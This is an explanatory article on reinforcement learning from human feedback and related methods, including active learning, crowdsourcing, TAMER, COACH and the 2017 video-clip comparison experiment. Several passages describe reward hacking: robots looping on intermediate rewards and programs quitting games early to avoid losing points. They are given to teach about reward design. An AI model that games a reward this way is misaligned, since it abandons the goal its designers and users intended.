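# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and its relation to active learning, crowdsourcing and other ways of learning with people

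## How machines learn with people, and where human feedback fits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train AI systems. People judge what a system does, an algorithm turns their judgements into a numerical reward, and the system learns to behave in ways that increase the reward. Researchers have applied RLHF to robots, video games and image generators, and it became widely known through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It is one of several methods that involve people in machine learning, and it borrows from most of the others.

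### Policy and reward

Take a warehouse robot that restocks shelves, an example from *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field. At each moment the robot is in some state (what its camera shows, where its arm is) and takes an action, such as closing its gripper. Its policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, by which it chooses its actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer also writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each state. The return of a whole run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

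return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot earns 1 for putting a tin on the shelf and 0 for everything else. If it shelves the tin on the third step, the return is 0.9², or 0.81. If it takes until the tenth step, the return is about 0.39. The learning algorithm tries many runs and adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

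A robot trained by reinforcement learning learns from rewards, without being shown the right movement. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2009) uses chess to explain how this differs from supervised learning. A supervised learner studies positions from a database, with labels showing which moves led to wins. A reinforcement learner plays games and collects rewards, for instance for capturing a queen. It also has to try moves whose outcome is uncertain, or it will keep repeating what worked early on and never find anything better.

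The hard part is writing the reward. A robot that starts by moving its arm more or less at random will almost never shelve a tin, so nearly every run returns 0 and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. The designer may therefore add a smaller reward for progress, say 0.3 for lifting the tin off the trolley. If the run ends once the tin is on the shelf, a robot that lifts it on the first step and shelves it on the third earns 0.3 + 0.81 = 1.11. A robot that lifts the tin on the first step, drops it back on the second and repeats this forever earns about 1.58, so it scores higher under the designer's formula even though it never shelves the tin.

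Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues call this reward hacking in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They describe real programs that pursued intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Other aims, such as handling jars gently or driving considerately through a busy city, are hard to put into a formula at all.

### Methods that keep people in the loop

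Human-in-the-loop learning is machine learning in which people supply information repeatedly during training. Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, classify its methods by who controls the process. The system controls it in active learning, human experts control it in machine teaching, and the two interact more closely in interactive machine learning. This classification is useful but coarse, because a single application can leave some choices to the algorithm and others to the person. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) argues for looking at each choice separately.

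In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people should label, usually to train a classifier or some other predictor. The aim is to reduce the work of labelling, which can be slow. Settles cites an estimate that marking up speech sound by sound takes 400 times as long as the recording, or nearly seven hours for one minute. He illustrates the possible saving with 400 artificial data points in two overlapping groups. A model trained on 30 randomly chosen labels classified 70% of the remaining points correctly, while one trained on 30 labels chosen where the model was least certain classified 90% correctly. On a real task, telling baseball articles from hockey articles, accuracy with 30 labels was 81% when the algorithm chose the examples and 73% when they were chosen at random. The gain can disappear when some examples take much longer to label than others and the algorithm ignores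 this.

Crowdsourcing divides a labelling task among many workers and combines their answers. Vaughan (2018), in *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, describes how it works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A requester posts tasks with a price, workers choose which to do, and the requester approves the work and pays. The requester decides what to ask, and the result is a labelled dataset for training a model. Because workers make mistakes or hurry, requesters often give the same item to several people and use statistical methods to reconcile their answers. A project can combine crowdsourcing with active learning, using active learning to choose the questions and crowdsourcing to find people to answer them.

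Learning from demonstrations requires more work from the person, who performs the task and usually decides what to show. They might, for example, steer a robot's arm by remote control. An algorithm can then copy the person's actions directly (behavioural cloning), or infer a reward function that would explain those actions and train a policy on it (inverse reinforcement learning).

Like RLHF, inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from people, but Kaufmann and colleagues list several difficulties with it. Many rewards can explain the same demonstration. For example, a worker who puts every tin on the middle shelf may think tins belong there, or may have a bad back. The method also needs someone who can do the task well, and the learner struggles to do better than that person. People also don't always act as they would like a machine to act. Asking people to judge a machine's attempts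 avoids many of these problems. Someone who could never operate a robot arm can still tell which of two attempts went better, and they are judging the machine's behaviour rather than demonstrating their own.

Interactive reinforcement learning is the closest relative of RLHF. People step in while a reinforcement learner practises, offering praise, advice about the next action or hints about what to explore. They often choose when to step in, and the system learns the policy itself. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the purpose as speeding up or improving learning, especially where rewards are rare. In many such systems, the human input only supplements the designer's reward function.

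### What sets RLHF apart

Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the part of interactive reinforcement learning in which feedback defines the objective. They selected work for their survey using a set of criteria, each of which distinguishes RLHF from a related method.

In RLHF, human feedback must be the only source of truth about the objective. This excludes systems in which people help a robot towards a goal that a designer has already written down. The system must also learn a reward model, a network trained on the judgements of raters (the people who judge its behaviour) to give any behaviour a numerical score. Raters could in principle give rewards directly, but they would have to do so at least once in every run, training would stall while it waited for them, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. A trained reward model can score any number of further attempts by the policy,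 and researchers can test it separately before any policy depends on it.

Feedback must arrive during training, which excludes pure imitation and pure inverse reinforcement learning. The learner must also be able to continue without waiting for the person, who can answer a batch of questions and then leave.

In each round, the policy first makes some attempts at the task. The system picks queries, which are questions to a rater, such as which of two video clips is better. The raters answer, and the system trains the reward model on all the answers so far. This training usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance a rater prefers one clip depends on the difference between the two clips' scores. The system then trains the policy to get higher scores from the reward model, and the policy's new attempts supply material for the next queries.

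These criteria describe the core of RLHF, but people use the term much more broadly. They apply it even when they collected all the judgements before training began, or when they adjust the policy directly on the judgements without a reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues themselves count the second case as RLHF, though it was not their focus.

Preference-based reinforcement learning is an older term than RLHF. It refers to learning the objective from statements that one behaviour is better than another, an idea that two groups introduced independently in 2011. "RLHF" came into use about a decade later, at first with the same meaning. Christiano and colleagues used the older name for their 2017 experiment, which many papers cite as the founding work of RLHF. Some writers reserve the older name for methods without a reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues use RLHF as the wider term, covering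 ratings, corrections and language as well as preferences, but Metz and colleagues observe that many people use it to mean preferences alone.

Some uses of the term "RLHF" conflict with the criteria above. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) reasonably classifies RLHF as interactive machine learning, but describes it as combining human insight with rewards from the environment. Under those criteria, a system that still relied on such rewards would not count as RLHF.

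### The difference from ordinary active learning

Choosing good queries is an active-learning problem, and RLHF researchers have adopted many of the field's methods, including acquisition functions, the formulas that rank possible queries by how useful their answers would be. But whereas Settles's 400 points existed before the algorithm chose any of them, the clips in RLHF have to be produced by the policy, so the learner generates the behaviour available for labelling as well as choosing what raters should label.

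Raters compare clips of the robot's own attempts, most of which are poor early in training, so a rater may have to compare a robot that is flailing with one that is facing the wall. As the policy improves, the clips change, and labels for behaviour the robot no longer shows are largely wasted. Unlike someone training a classifier on a fixed pool of photographs, the designer must also decide whether the robot should try something likely to score badly because a rater's opinion of it would improve the reward model.

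One solution is to generate behaviour solely to ask people about it. But a query that is very informative in theory can be impossible for a person to answer. Settles describes a 1992 active learning experiment by Baum and Lang in which a learner generated its own images of handwritten characters for people to identify. Many were hybrids that contained no recognisable symbol.

RLHF does not require active learning. Some systems pick their queries at random, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that this has sometimes performed competitively.

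### Kinds of feedback

A rater can do more than choose between clips. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues weigh the main options for teaching robots, and most of their points also apply to text.

| Feedback | What the rater does | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Rates one attempt as good or bad, or from 1 to 5 | Simple to give | Standards vary between people and with attention; gives little guidance on what to change |
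| Comparison or ranking | Picks the better of two attempts, or orders several | Works even when nobody knows the ideal behaviour | No absolute measure; hard to answer if all the attempts are bad |
| Correction | Adjusts the robot's grip before a jar slips | Aims at the exact fault | The rater must spot the fault and know the remedy |
| Demonstration | Stocks the shelf by remote control | Concrete, and effective for complex tasks | Laborious; needs skill and covers few situations |
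| Language | Tells the robot to turn the labels outwards | Can express reasons and general rules | Someone must build a way to turn the words into a reward |

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put these on a common footing by treating each as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison the set holds two runs. In a demonstration it holds every run the person could have performed. They then assume that better options are more likely choices:

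P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random and reveals nothing, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option.

The number of possible answers limits how much information one answer can convey. A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. Four clips have 24 possible orders, so a full ranking can carry about 4.6 bits, but the rater has to watch all four clips and keep them apart in memory. Ranking is somewhat more worthwhile with text, because much of the work is reading the background to the question, and the rater only has to do that once to judge several answers. A demonstration selects one run from an enormous number of possible runs, so it can convey far more than a comparison or a ranking if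 the demonstrator is good.

Kaufmann and colleagues report work by Ghosal and others which found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people chose very reliably, but that comparisons were the better option otherwise. Since reliability changes with skill and tiredness, the best kind of feedback can change during a project. A common compromise is to train the policy on a few demonstrations first, so that it does something worth judging, and then refine it with comparisons.

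### Four questions to ask of an RLHF system

An algorithm, a designer who samples at random, or the rater may choose the query. Metz and colleagues point out that optional feedback, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, tends to come from people with a strong reaction, so it means something different from an answer to a direct question. A lack of feedback may indicate approval, or it may carry no information.

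What a machine learns from human feedback depends on who gives it. The owner of a household robot can teach it their own taste, while paid crowd workers may disagree with one another or with the eventual users. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) describes a tendency to treat people as labelling "oracles", a word that makes it easy to forget that labels come from particular people.

A system can misinterpret a person's feedback. An algorithm may treat "bad" as a rating of the robot's last movement when the rater meant the whole attempt, or was reacting to what the robot seemed about to do. Most methods also assume that the rater already had a settled preference before being asked. Psychologists have found that people often form their preferences while answering, and that wording and order can sway them.

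Feedback can be collected online, with raters judging the current policy's output during training, or offline, with raters judging a fixed set of examples once, before training. Offline collection is easier to organise, but the policy keeps changing after the raters have finished, so the reward model then has to score behaviour unlike anything they saw.

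## TAMER and COACH: a trainer's praise and punishment as the signal

The simplest way to turn human judgement into a training signal comes from dog training. A person watches a robot or game character and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad". Researchers call this shaping, a term from animal psychology, and usually call the person a trainer. The trainer doesn't have to write code. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) notes that people have used such signals to teach animals to guide the blind and find mines in the ocean.

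The trainer chooses when to comment, and the learner never asks for feedback. The hard part is working out what a key press means. Two influential methods, TAMER (2009) and COACH (2017), interpret it differently, and neither uses the most obvious interpretation.

### Why praise fails as an ordinary reward

The obvious answer is that a key press is a reward like any other, and that the learner should maximise its return.

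Suppose a virtual dog stands on the first of four squares in a row, and the session ends when it reaches the fourth. The trainer gives 1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away, because she doesn't like to scold. A dog that walks straight to the goal collects 3. A dog that keeps stepping forward and back collects 0.5 per round trip, so it has 3.5 after seven round trips and can carry on forever. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the direct walk is worth about 2.97 and the endless back-and-forth about 25.4, so a learner that maximises return will never go to the goal. The robot that kept lifting and dropping its tin did so because a designer had written a bad formula, but here the same problem comes from the trainer's reluctance to scold.

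Trainers usually praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked at 46 people who had taught programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car out of a valley. Forty-five gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise although their programs couldn't clear ten lines a game.

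The researchers then took models of the feedback from 19 of the car trainers and had a learner maximise each one. With γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score, and at 0.99, 18 did. The researchers watched five of the learners trained at γ = 1, and each was repeating a loop.

One remedy is to set γ to 0, so that the learner considers only the feedback for its next action. The dog then compares 1 with −0.5 and walks to the goal. When Knox and Stone had people train a simulated robot on a 30-square grid, success was highest at γ = 0 and fell as γ rose. But a learner with γ = 0 can't work backwards from praise at the goal, so the trainer has to guide every move.

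Another remedy, tested in a second version of the grid task, is to send the robot back to the start when it reaches the goal and let it keep earning rewards. The dog in the example could then earn 1 per step by repeating the walk, compared with 0.25 per step by shuffling. Robots with γ at 0.99 learned well in this version, and they learned where the goal was as well as the route to it. The remedy was less reliable for learners that mostly update their estimates for nearby squares, as many practical algorithms do.

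People don't seem to intend their praise as reward for a learner to accumulate. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, used a virtual animal-training task to test whether teachers expect a learner to maximise its total reward or to treat each signal as a comment on what it has just done. Both experiments, one with isolated actions and one with a learner that changed over time, favoured the second account.

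### TAMER: predicting the trainer's feedback

TAMER stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that the trainer has in mind a function H(s,a), which gives the feedback that action a deserves in state s. The program learns an estimate, Ĥ(s,a). It doesn't need to add up future feedback, because an attentive trainer has already considered where an action will lead.

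At each time step the program checks for a key press. If there is one, it adjusts its model to reduce the difference between the feedback it predicted and the feedback it received. If there isn't, it leaves the model unchanged, since a silent trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped watching. The program then predicts the feedback for every action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest prediction. Random exploration is often unnecessary, because repeated punishment lowers the prediction for an action until another action has a higher one, and the program tries that instead.

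People take at least 0.2 seconds to react, and the program may have acted again by then. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over recent actions, in proportion to the chance that the trainer was responding to each one. In the car task, an action lasted about 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so the latest action gets no credit. The one before it, which ran from 300 to 150 milliseconds before the key press, covers a quarter of the possible delays and gets 25%. The two before that get 37.5% each.

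Nine people trained Tetris programs this way, and by the third game the programs were clearing about 66 lines on average. Most algorithms that learned from the game's own score were still near zero by then. But TAMER levelled off early, while the best of those algorithms cleared more than 500,000 lines after 3,000 games. In the car task, the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

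*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists TAMER among the first methods that resemble modern RLHF. TAMER has a reward model, and people are the only source of the objective. However, it takes the action that the reward model scores highest, without a separate stage of reinforcement learning.

### The virtual-dog experiment

TAMER's designers suspected that H might change during training, because a trainer might expect more from a learner as it improved. As of 2009 they had not tested this. Others had noticed that trainers give less feedback as a session goes on, perhaps because their standards rise or because they get tired.

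MacGlashan and colleagues found a way to separate the two. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing some green ones. After each step, the worker moved a slider between −50 and 50, labeled from a mild electric shock and scolding up to praise and treats. The researchers told each worker that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest safe route.

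The dog was in fact following a script. For two rounds it behaved as the researchers had led the worker to expect, and in the third round every dog took the "alright" route. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that round, which was the same step for every dog.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback for the same "alright" step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
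| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Tiredness doesn't explain a change from praise to punishment, though it might explain weaker feedback. The difference between the alright and good dogs was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that people punish a decline more than a lack of progress. The workers had also heard in advance how good their dog was, which may have influenced them as much as watching it did.

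MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent because it depends on the learner's current behavior as well as on the action. This is a problem for TAMER, because Ĥ(s,a) stores only one value for each action in each state. If a trainer praises a step in the first minute and punishes it in the tenth, the model has to shift from one value to the other, and its estimates in between match neither.

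### Feedback as an advantage

Reinforcement learning already had a quantity that behaves like this. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. Let V(s) be the expected return if it follows the policy from the start, which is the average of the Q values weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The advantage is the difference:

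A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

It measures how much better or worse an action is than what the learner would normally do.

Suppose the dog has three routes whose Q values stay fixed while it learns: 2 for crossing the green squares, 6 for the detour and 10 for the shortest safe route. Early on, it crosses the green squares 90% of the time and takes each of the other routes 5% of the time. V is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.6, so the detour has an advantage of 6 − 2.6 = 3.4 and earns praise. Later, the dog takes the shortest safe route 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. V has risen to 9.4, so the detour now has an advantage of 6 − 9.4 = −3.4 and earns blame.

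The best route's advantage falls from 7.4 to 0.6 over the same period. Similarly, trainers save effort by no longer praising a habit once the learner has it.

The advantage doesn't exactly match the feedback in the experiment. For a dog that always takes the detour, the detour's advantage is 0, yet workers gave the alright dog −18.3 on average. They may have been comparing the detour partly with the route they wanted.

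### COACH: putting the trainer in the algorithm

COACH stands for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It builds on policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters θ a little at a time in the direction that raises the expected return J. For a policy π, that direction is an average over the actions the learner takes:

∇J = E[∇log π(a|s) × Q(s,a)]

Here ∇log π(a|s) is the change in θ that makes action a more likely in state s. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s,a) leaves the average unchanged. V(s) is the same for every action, and since probabilities must add up to 1, making some actions likelier makes others less likely by the same total, so the V(s) terms cancel. That gives:

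∇J = E[∇log π(a|s) × A(s,a)]

In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second component that estimates the advantage from rewards. COACH has no such component and uses the trainer's feedback f instead. After each action, with a learning rate α, the update is:

change in θ = α × f × ∇log π(a|s)

Suppose the dog's policy stores one preference number per route and α is 0.1. If the early dog takes the detour and the trainer gives 3.4, one update raises the chance of the detour from 5% to about 8.8%. If the later dog takes it and the trainer gives −3.4, the chance drops from 5% to about 2.8%. Both updates improve the policy, even though the trainer gave opposite feedback for the same route.

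If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. But trainers can't see the policy's probabilities and have to guess them from what the learner does.

### Trials on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. COACH applied each signal to the robot's action about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. The weight halved about every 0.45 seconds for +1 and −1, but took nearly four minutes to halve for +4, so the trainer could use +4 to reward a whole sequence of actions.

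The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and then pressed +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but failed to learn this one or to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.

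TAMER also tended to forget earlier training. In one scenario, the trainer wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. She first gave many rapid rewards for staying still in front of the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still at first, but it drove forward after the trainer rewarded it once.

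Suppose the burst of rewards had raised TAMER's prediction for staying still to 10, and its prediction for driving forward was 4. TAMER treats a reward of 1 as evidence that staying still is worth only 1, so it lowers that prediction, and once the prediction falls below 4, the robot drives off. Under COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

This is good evidence of a flaw in TAMER, but weaker evidence that COACH would suit ordinary users. The only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used techniques that COACH supports, and the team designed the last scenario to expose this flaw.

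### Policy Shaping and Deep TAMER

Policy Shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, treats feedback as a label that an action is right or wrong. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give its formula. If C is the chance that any one label is correct, and Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, then:

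P(action is good) = C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, an action with four "right" labels and two "wrong" ones has a probability of about 0.94. The learner multiplies this by the probability it would give the action based on its own experience of the environment's rewards, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The method allows for careless trainers, but it assumes that a right action stays right. Two early "right" labels for the detour and two later "wrong" ones would cancel out and leave a probability of 0.5.

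The original TAMER used a simple linear model, which couldn't handle raw images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a neural network and tested the new version on the Atari game Bowling. Before training, they taught part of the network to compress two game screens from 51,200 numbers to 100. During training, the program stored the trainer's feedback and reused it many times.

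Nine people each trained a program for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the programs outscored their trainers after seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up better than the person who trained them. Five people who used the original TAMER on the same screens made no progress. Standard deep reinforcement learning had failed to learn the game well even after at least 50 million steps, probably because points are so rare in it. The result supports the idea that a trainer can teach a skill beyond their own, at least in a game where good play is easy to recognise.

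Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) did the same for COACH in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Their program learned tasks in the 3D game Minecraft from raw images and 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback.

### The cost of a live trainer

Deep TAMER's trainers gave about 1,000 signals in 15 minutes, or roughly one a second. That is manageable for Bowling, but many tasks take far more practice. The 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues, which learned a reward from people's comparisons of short clips, trained for around 10 million steps. A live trainer would need nearly six days without a break to watch that many steps at Bowling's speed of 20 a second. Running the simulator faster would help little, because a person can't watch much faster than that. COACH also stops learning when the trainer leaves, because its policy changes only in response to feedback.

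Live feedback also has to arrive within seconds of the action, which rules out tasks where nobody can tell until much later whether the action was good. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some trainers mostly rewarded correct actions, others mostly punished mistakes, and some hardly responded. In another experiment, researchers changed what a trainer's silence meant by changing the instructions. An algorithm with a fixed interpretation of feedback will misinterpret some trainers.

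Live shaping continues on a small scale, mainly in robotics and games. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines how a robot's appearance relates to trainers' bias towards praise. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of ways to teach robot hands, reports promising results from combining praise and blame with direct corrections. An expert can use a bad rating to remove actions that would spoil the training data.

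The interpretation of feedback as an advantage has held up well. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) accepts it and suggests it may apply to any signal that measures a learner against its current ability. It is still unknown whether other methods become unstable because they treat such signals as rewards.

Some recent work has nevertheless gone back to using live scores as rewards. GUIDE, a 2024 system, did so successfully on difficult visual tasks, but *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) points out that GUIDE needs a person throughout and that its results depend heavily on who that person is. Pref-GUIDE converts the live scores into comparisons between moments close together in time, because a trainer's standards have had little time to shift between them.

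## The 2017 video-clip experiment: learning a reward from comparisons

A rater who judges recordings doesn't have to watch the learner live. They can watch two short clips and say which is better while the learner keeps practising. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. The raters saw less than 1% of what the learners did. The experiment was the first large demonstration of RLHF in its modern form.

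### Earlier work on comparisons

The basic idea was several years old. In *APRIL* (2012), Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had combined reinforcement learning with active learning from a person's preferences between behaviours. Their raters compared whole runs of small tasks, and the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features. In the same year, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli proposed comparing short clips, but they tested the idea with simulated answers.

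Christiano and colleagues used neural networks, which need no hand-written features and can work from raw images. They also had real people compare short clips. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time.

### Three processes at once

The policy trains, raters compare clips of its behaviour, and the reward model learns from their comparisons, all at the same time. The system shows a rater two clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long. The rater picks the better one, calls a tie or clicks "can't tell". The system discards any pair marked "can't tell".

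The three processes run asynchronously, so the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it. The researchers chose policy-gradient methods, the family that includes COACH, because these had worked well with changing rewards in earlier studies.

They also asked more questions early on. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random. The rate then fell gradually, halving by the time the policy had practised for 2 million frames. This gave the reward model a reasonable start and still left some questions for behaviour that appeared later.

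### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, based on what the learner observed and did. The rater only says which clip was better, so the researchers needed a formula to connect the two. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in the 1950s to work out scores from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) ÷ (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

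Here R_A is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R_B is the sum over clip B. This is the general choice formula of Jeon, Milli and Dragan with two options and β set to 1. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose the rewards in clip A add up to 2 and those in clip B add up to 1. The formula then gives a 0.731 probability that the rater chooses A. The researchers also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708.

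Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicted the answers. For one comparison:

loss = −[μ_A × ln P(A preferred) + μ_B × ln P(B preferred)]

If the rater picks A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If the rater picks B, the values are swapped. For a tie, both are 0.5. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.708 = 0.345 if the rater picks A and −ln 0.292 = 1.231 if the rater picks B. The unexpected answer produces a higher loss and a larger adjustment.

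The 10% assumption matters most when one clip is obviously better. Suppose the two sums differ by 10 and the rater presses the wrong key. Without the assumption, the loss would be about 10, and training would strongly reduce the difference even though it was correct. With the assumption, the loss is about 3 and training barely changes the difference, because the formula already allows for mistakes.

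Raters never say which moment decided their choice. The network is trained to give each moment a reward so that the totals for the clips fit hundreds or thousands of choices. If Breakout clips in which the paddle hits the ball keep winning, whatever else happens in them, the simplest way to fit the choices is to give hitting the ball a high reward.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons of equally long clips can reveal only differences in reward, not its overall level. Adding 5 to the reward for every moment would raise the total for each 25-moment clip by 125, so the gap between two clips and the predicted answer would stay the same. Christiano and colleagues set the level themselves by shifting the predicted rewards so that they averaged zero.

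Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless when every run lasts equally long, but it can matter a great deal when the learner can end a run. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a task in which the learner loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. It scores −3 if it takes 3 steps and −10 if it takes 10, so it should reach the goal quickly. A reward with 2 added to every step fits the same comparisons equally well, but the scores become 3 and 10, so the learner should avoid the goal for as long as it can.

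Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem with constants by making every run the same length, although they gave a different reason for doing so. If a run ends whenever the robot falls over, the learner can pick up a hint about the task from the ending alone, and they wanted all such information to come from raters. Knox and colleagues suspect that the problem with constants partly explains why so many researchers use runs of equal length.

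Comparisons can also reveal how large a difference is, but only because raters are inconsistent. If 73% of answers favour clip A, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a gap of 1 between the clips' total rewards, and if 88% do, it implies a gap of 2. A rater who always picked the clip with the higher total would choose A every time in both cases, which would reveal only the order. This is why noisy comparisons carry more information about the reward than noiseless ones, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

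The order alone isn't enough when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues give the example of choosing between a safe 0 and a bet with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. A perfectly consistent rater ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the bet is worth taking only if the prize is 11.

The proof by Skalse and colleagues assumes unlimited answers and raters whose mistakes follow the formula exactly. Real projects have neither, so the sizes they recover are approximate.

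### Robots and Atari games

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task and game has a built-in reward, which the researchers hid from the learner and used only to measure its progress. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens.

Most raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received short instructions for each task, for example that the robot should move to the right as fast as possible. Those rating an Atari game first played it for five minutes. Raters took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average, and each experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

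For comparison, the researchers also trained policies on synthetic labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher built-in reward. They trained others by ordinary reinforcement learning on the built-in reward.

In the robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning, although training was less stable. Human labels were usually slightly less effective than synthetic ones, ranging from half as effective to equally effective depending on the task. The exception was a walking robot called Ant, which did much better with human labels. Raters were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which helped more than the built-in reward's bonus for staying upright.

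With 1,400 synthetic labels, policies did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before a true reward, so the policy got guidance sooner.

The Atari games were harder, and the researchers collected 5,500 human answers for each. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the policy matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert, synthetic labels eventually gave similar results, but more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, the policies trained on synthetic labels improved a lot but never reached that level.

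On most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggest this may be because raters made mistakes, contractors working on the same game disagreed, or labels arrived unevenly, so that too many covered the same stage of the policy's learning.

On Qbert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because a 1.7-second clip of the game can be hard to understand. On the driving game Enduro, the policy trained on human answers did better than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with a similar algorithm. A learner that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns points, but the raters favoured any progress towards overtaking.

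The results from human feedback are less certain than those from synthetic feedback, because each comes from a single run rather than an average of three or five. One of the authors also gave the answers for two of the eight robot tasks. The researchers estimated that training one Atari player cost about $25 in computing and, at the US minimum wage, about $36 in human labour.

### A backflip, and a robot that seemed to grasp

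The method is most useful when no reward exists. The researchers used about 900 answers to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work, this took less than an hour of a rater's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the robot trained on it could do a backflip, but much less elegantly.

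The researchers taught another simulated robot to run on one leg with 800 answers. With about 1,300, they taught an agent playing Enduro to stay level with other cars, although the game rewards passing them. It did this for much of each run but did worse when the background changed. The researchers gave all of these answers themselves, so the results show what the method can do with raters who know exactly what they want.

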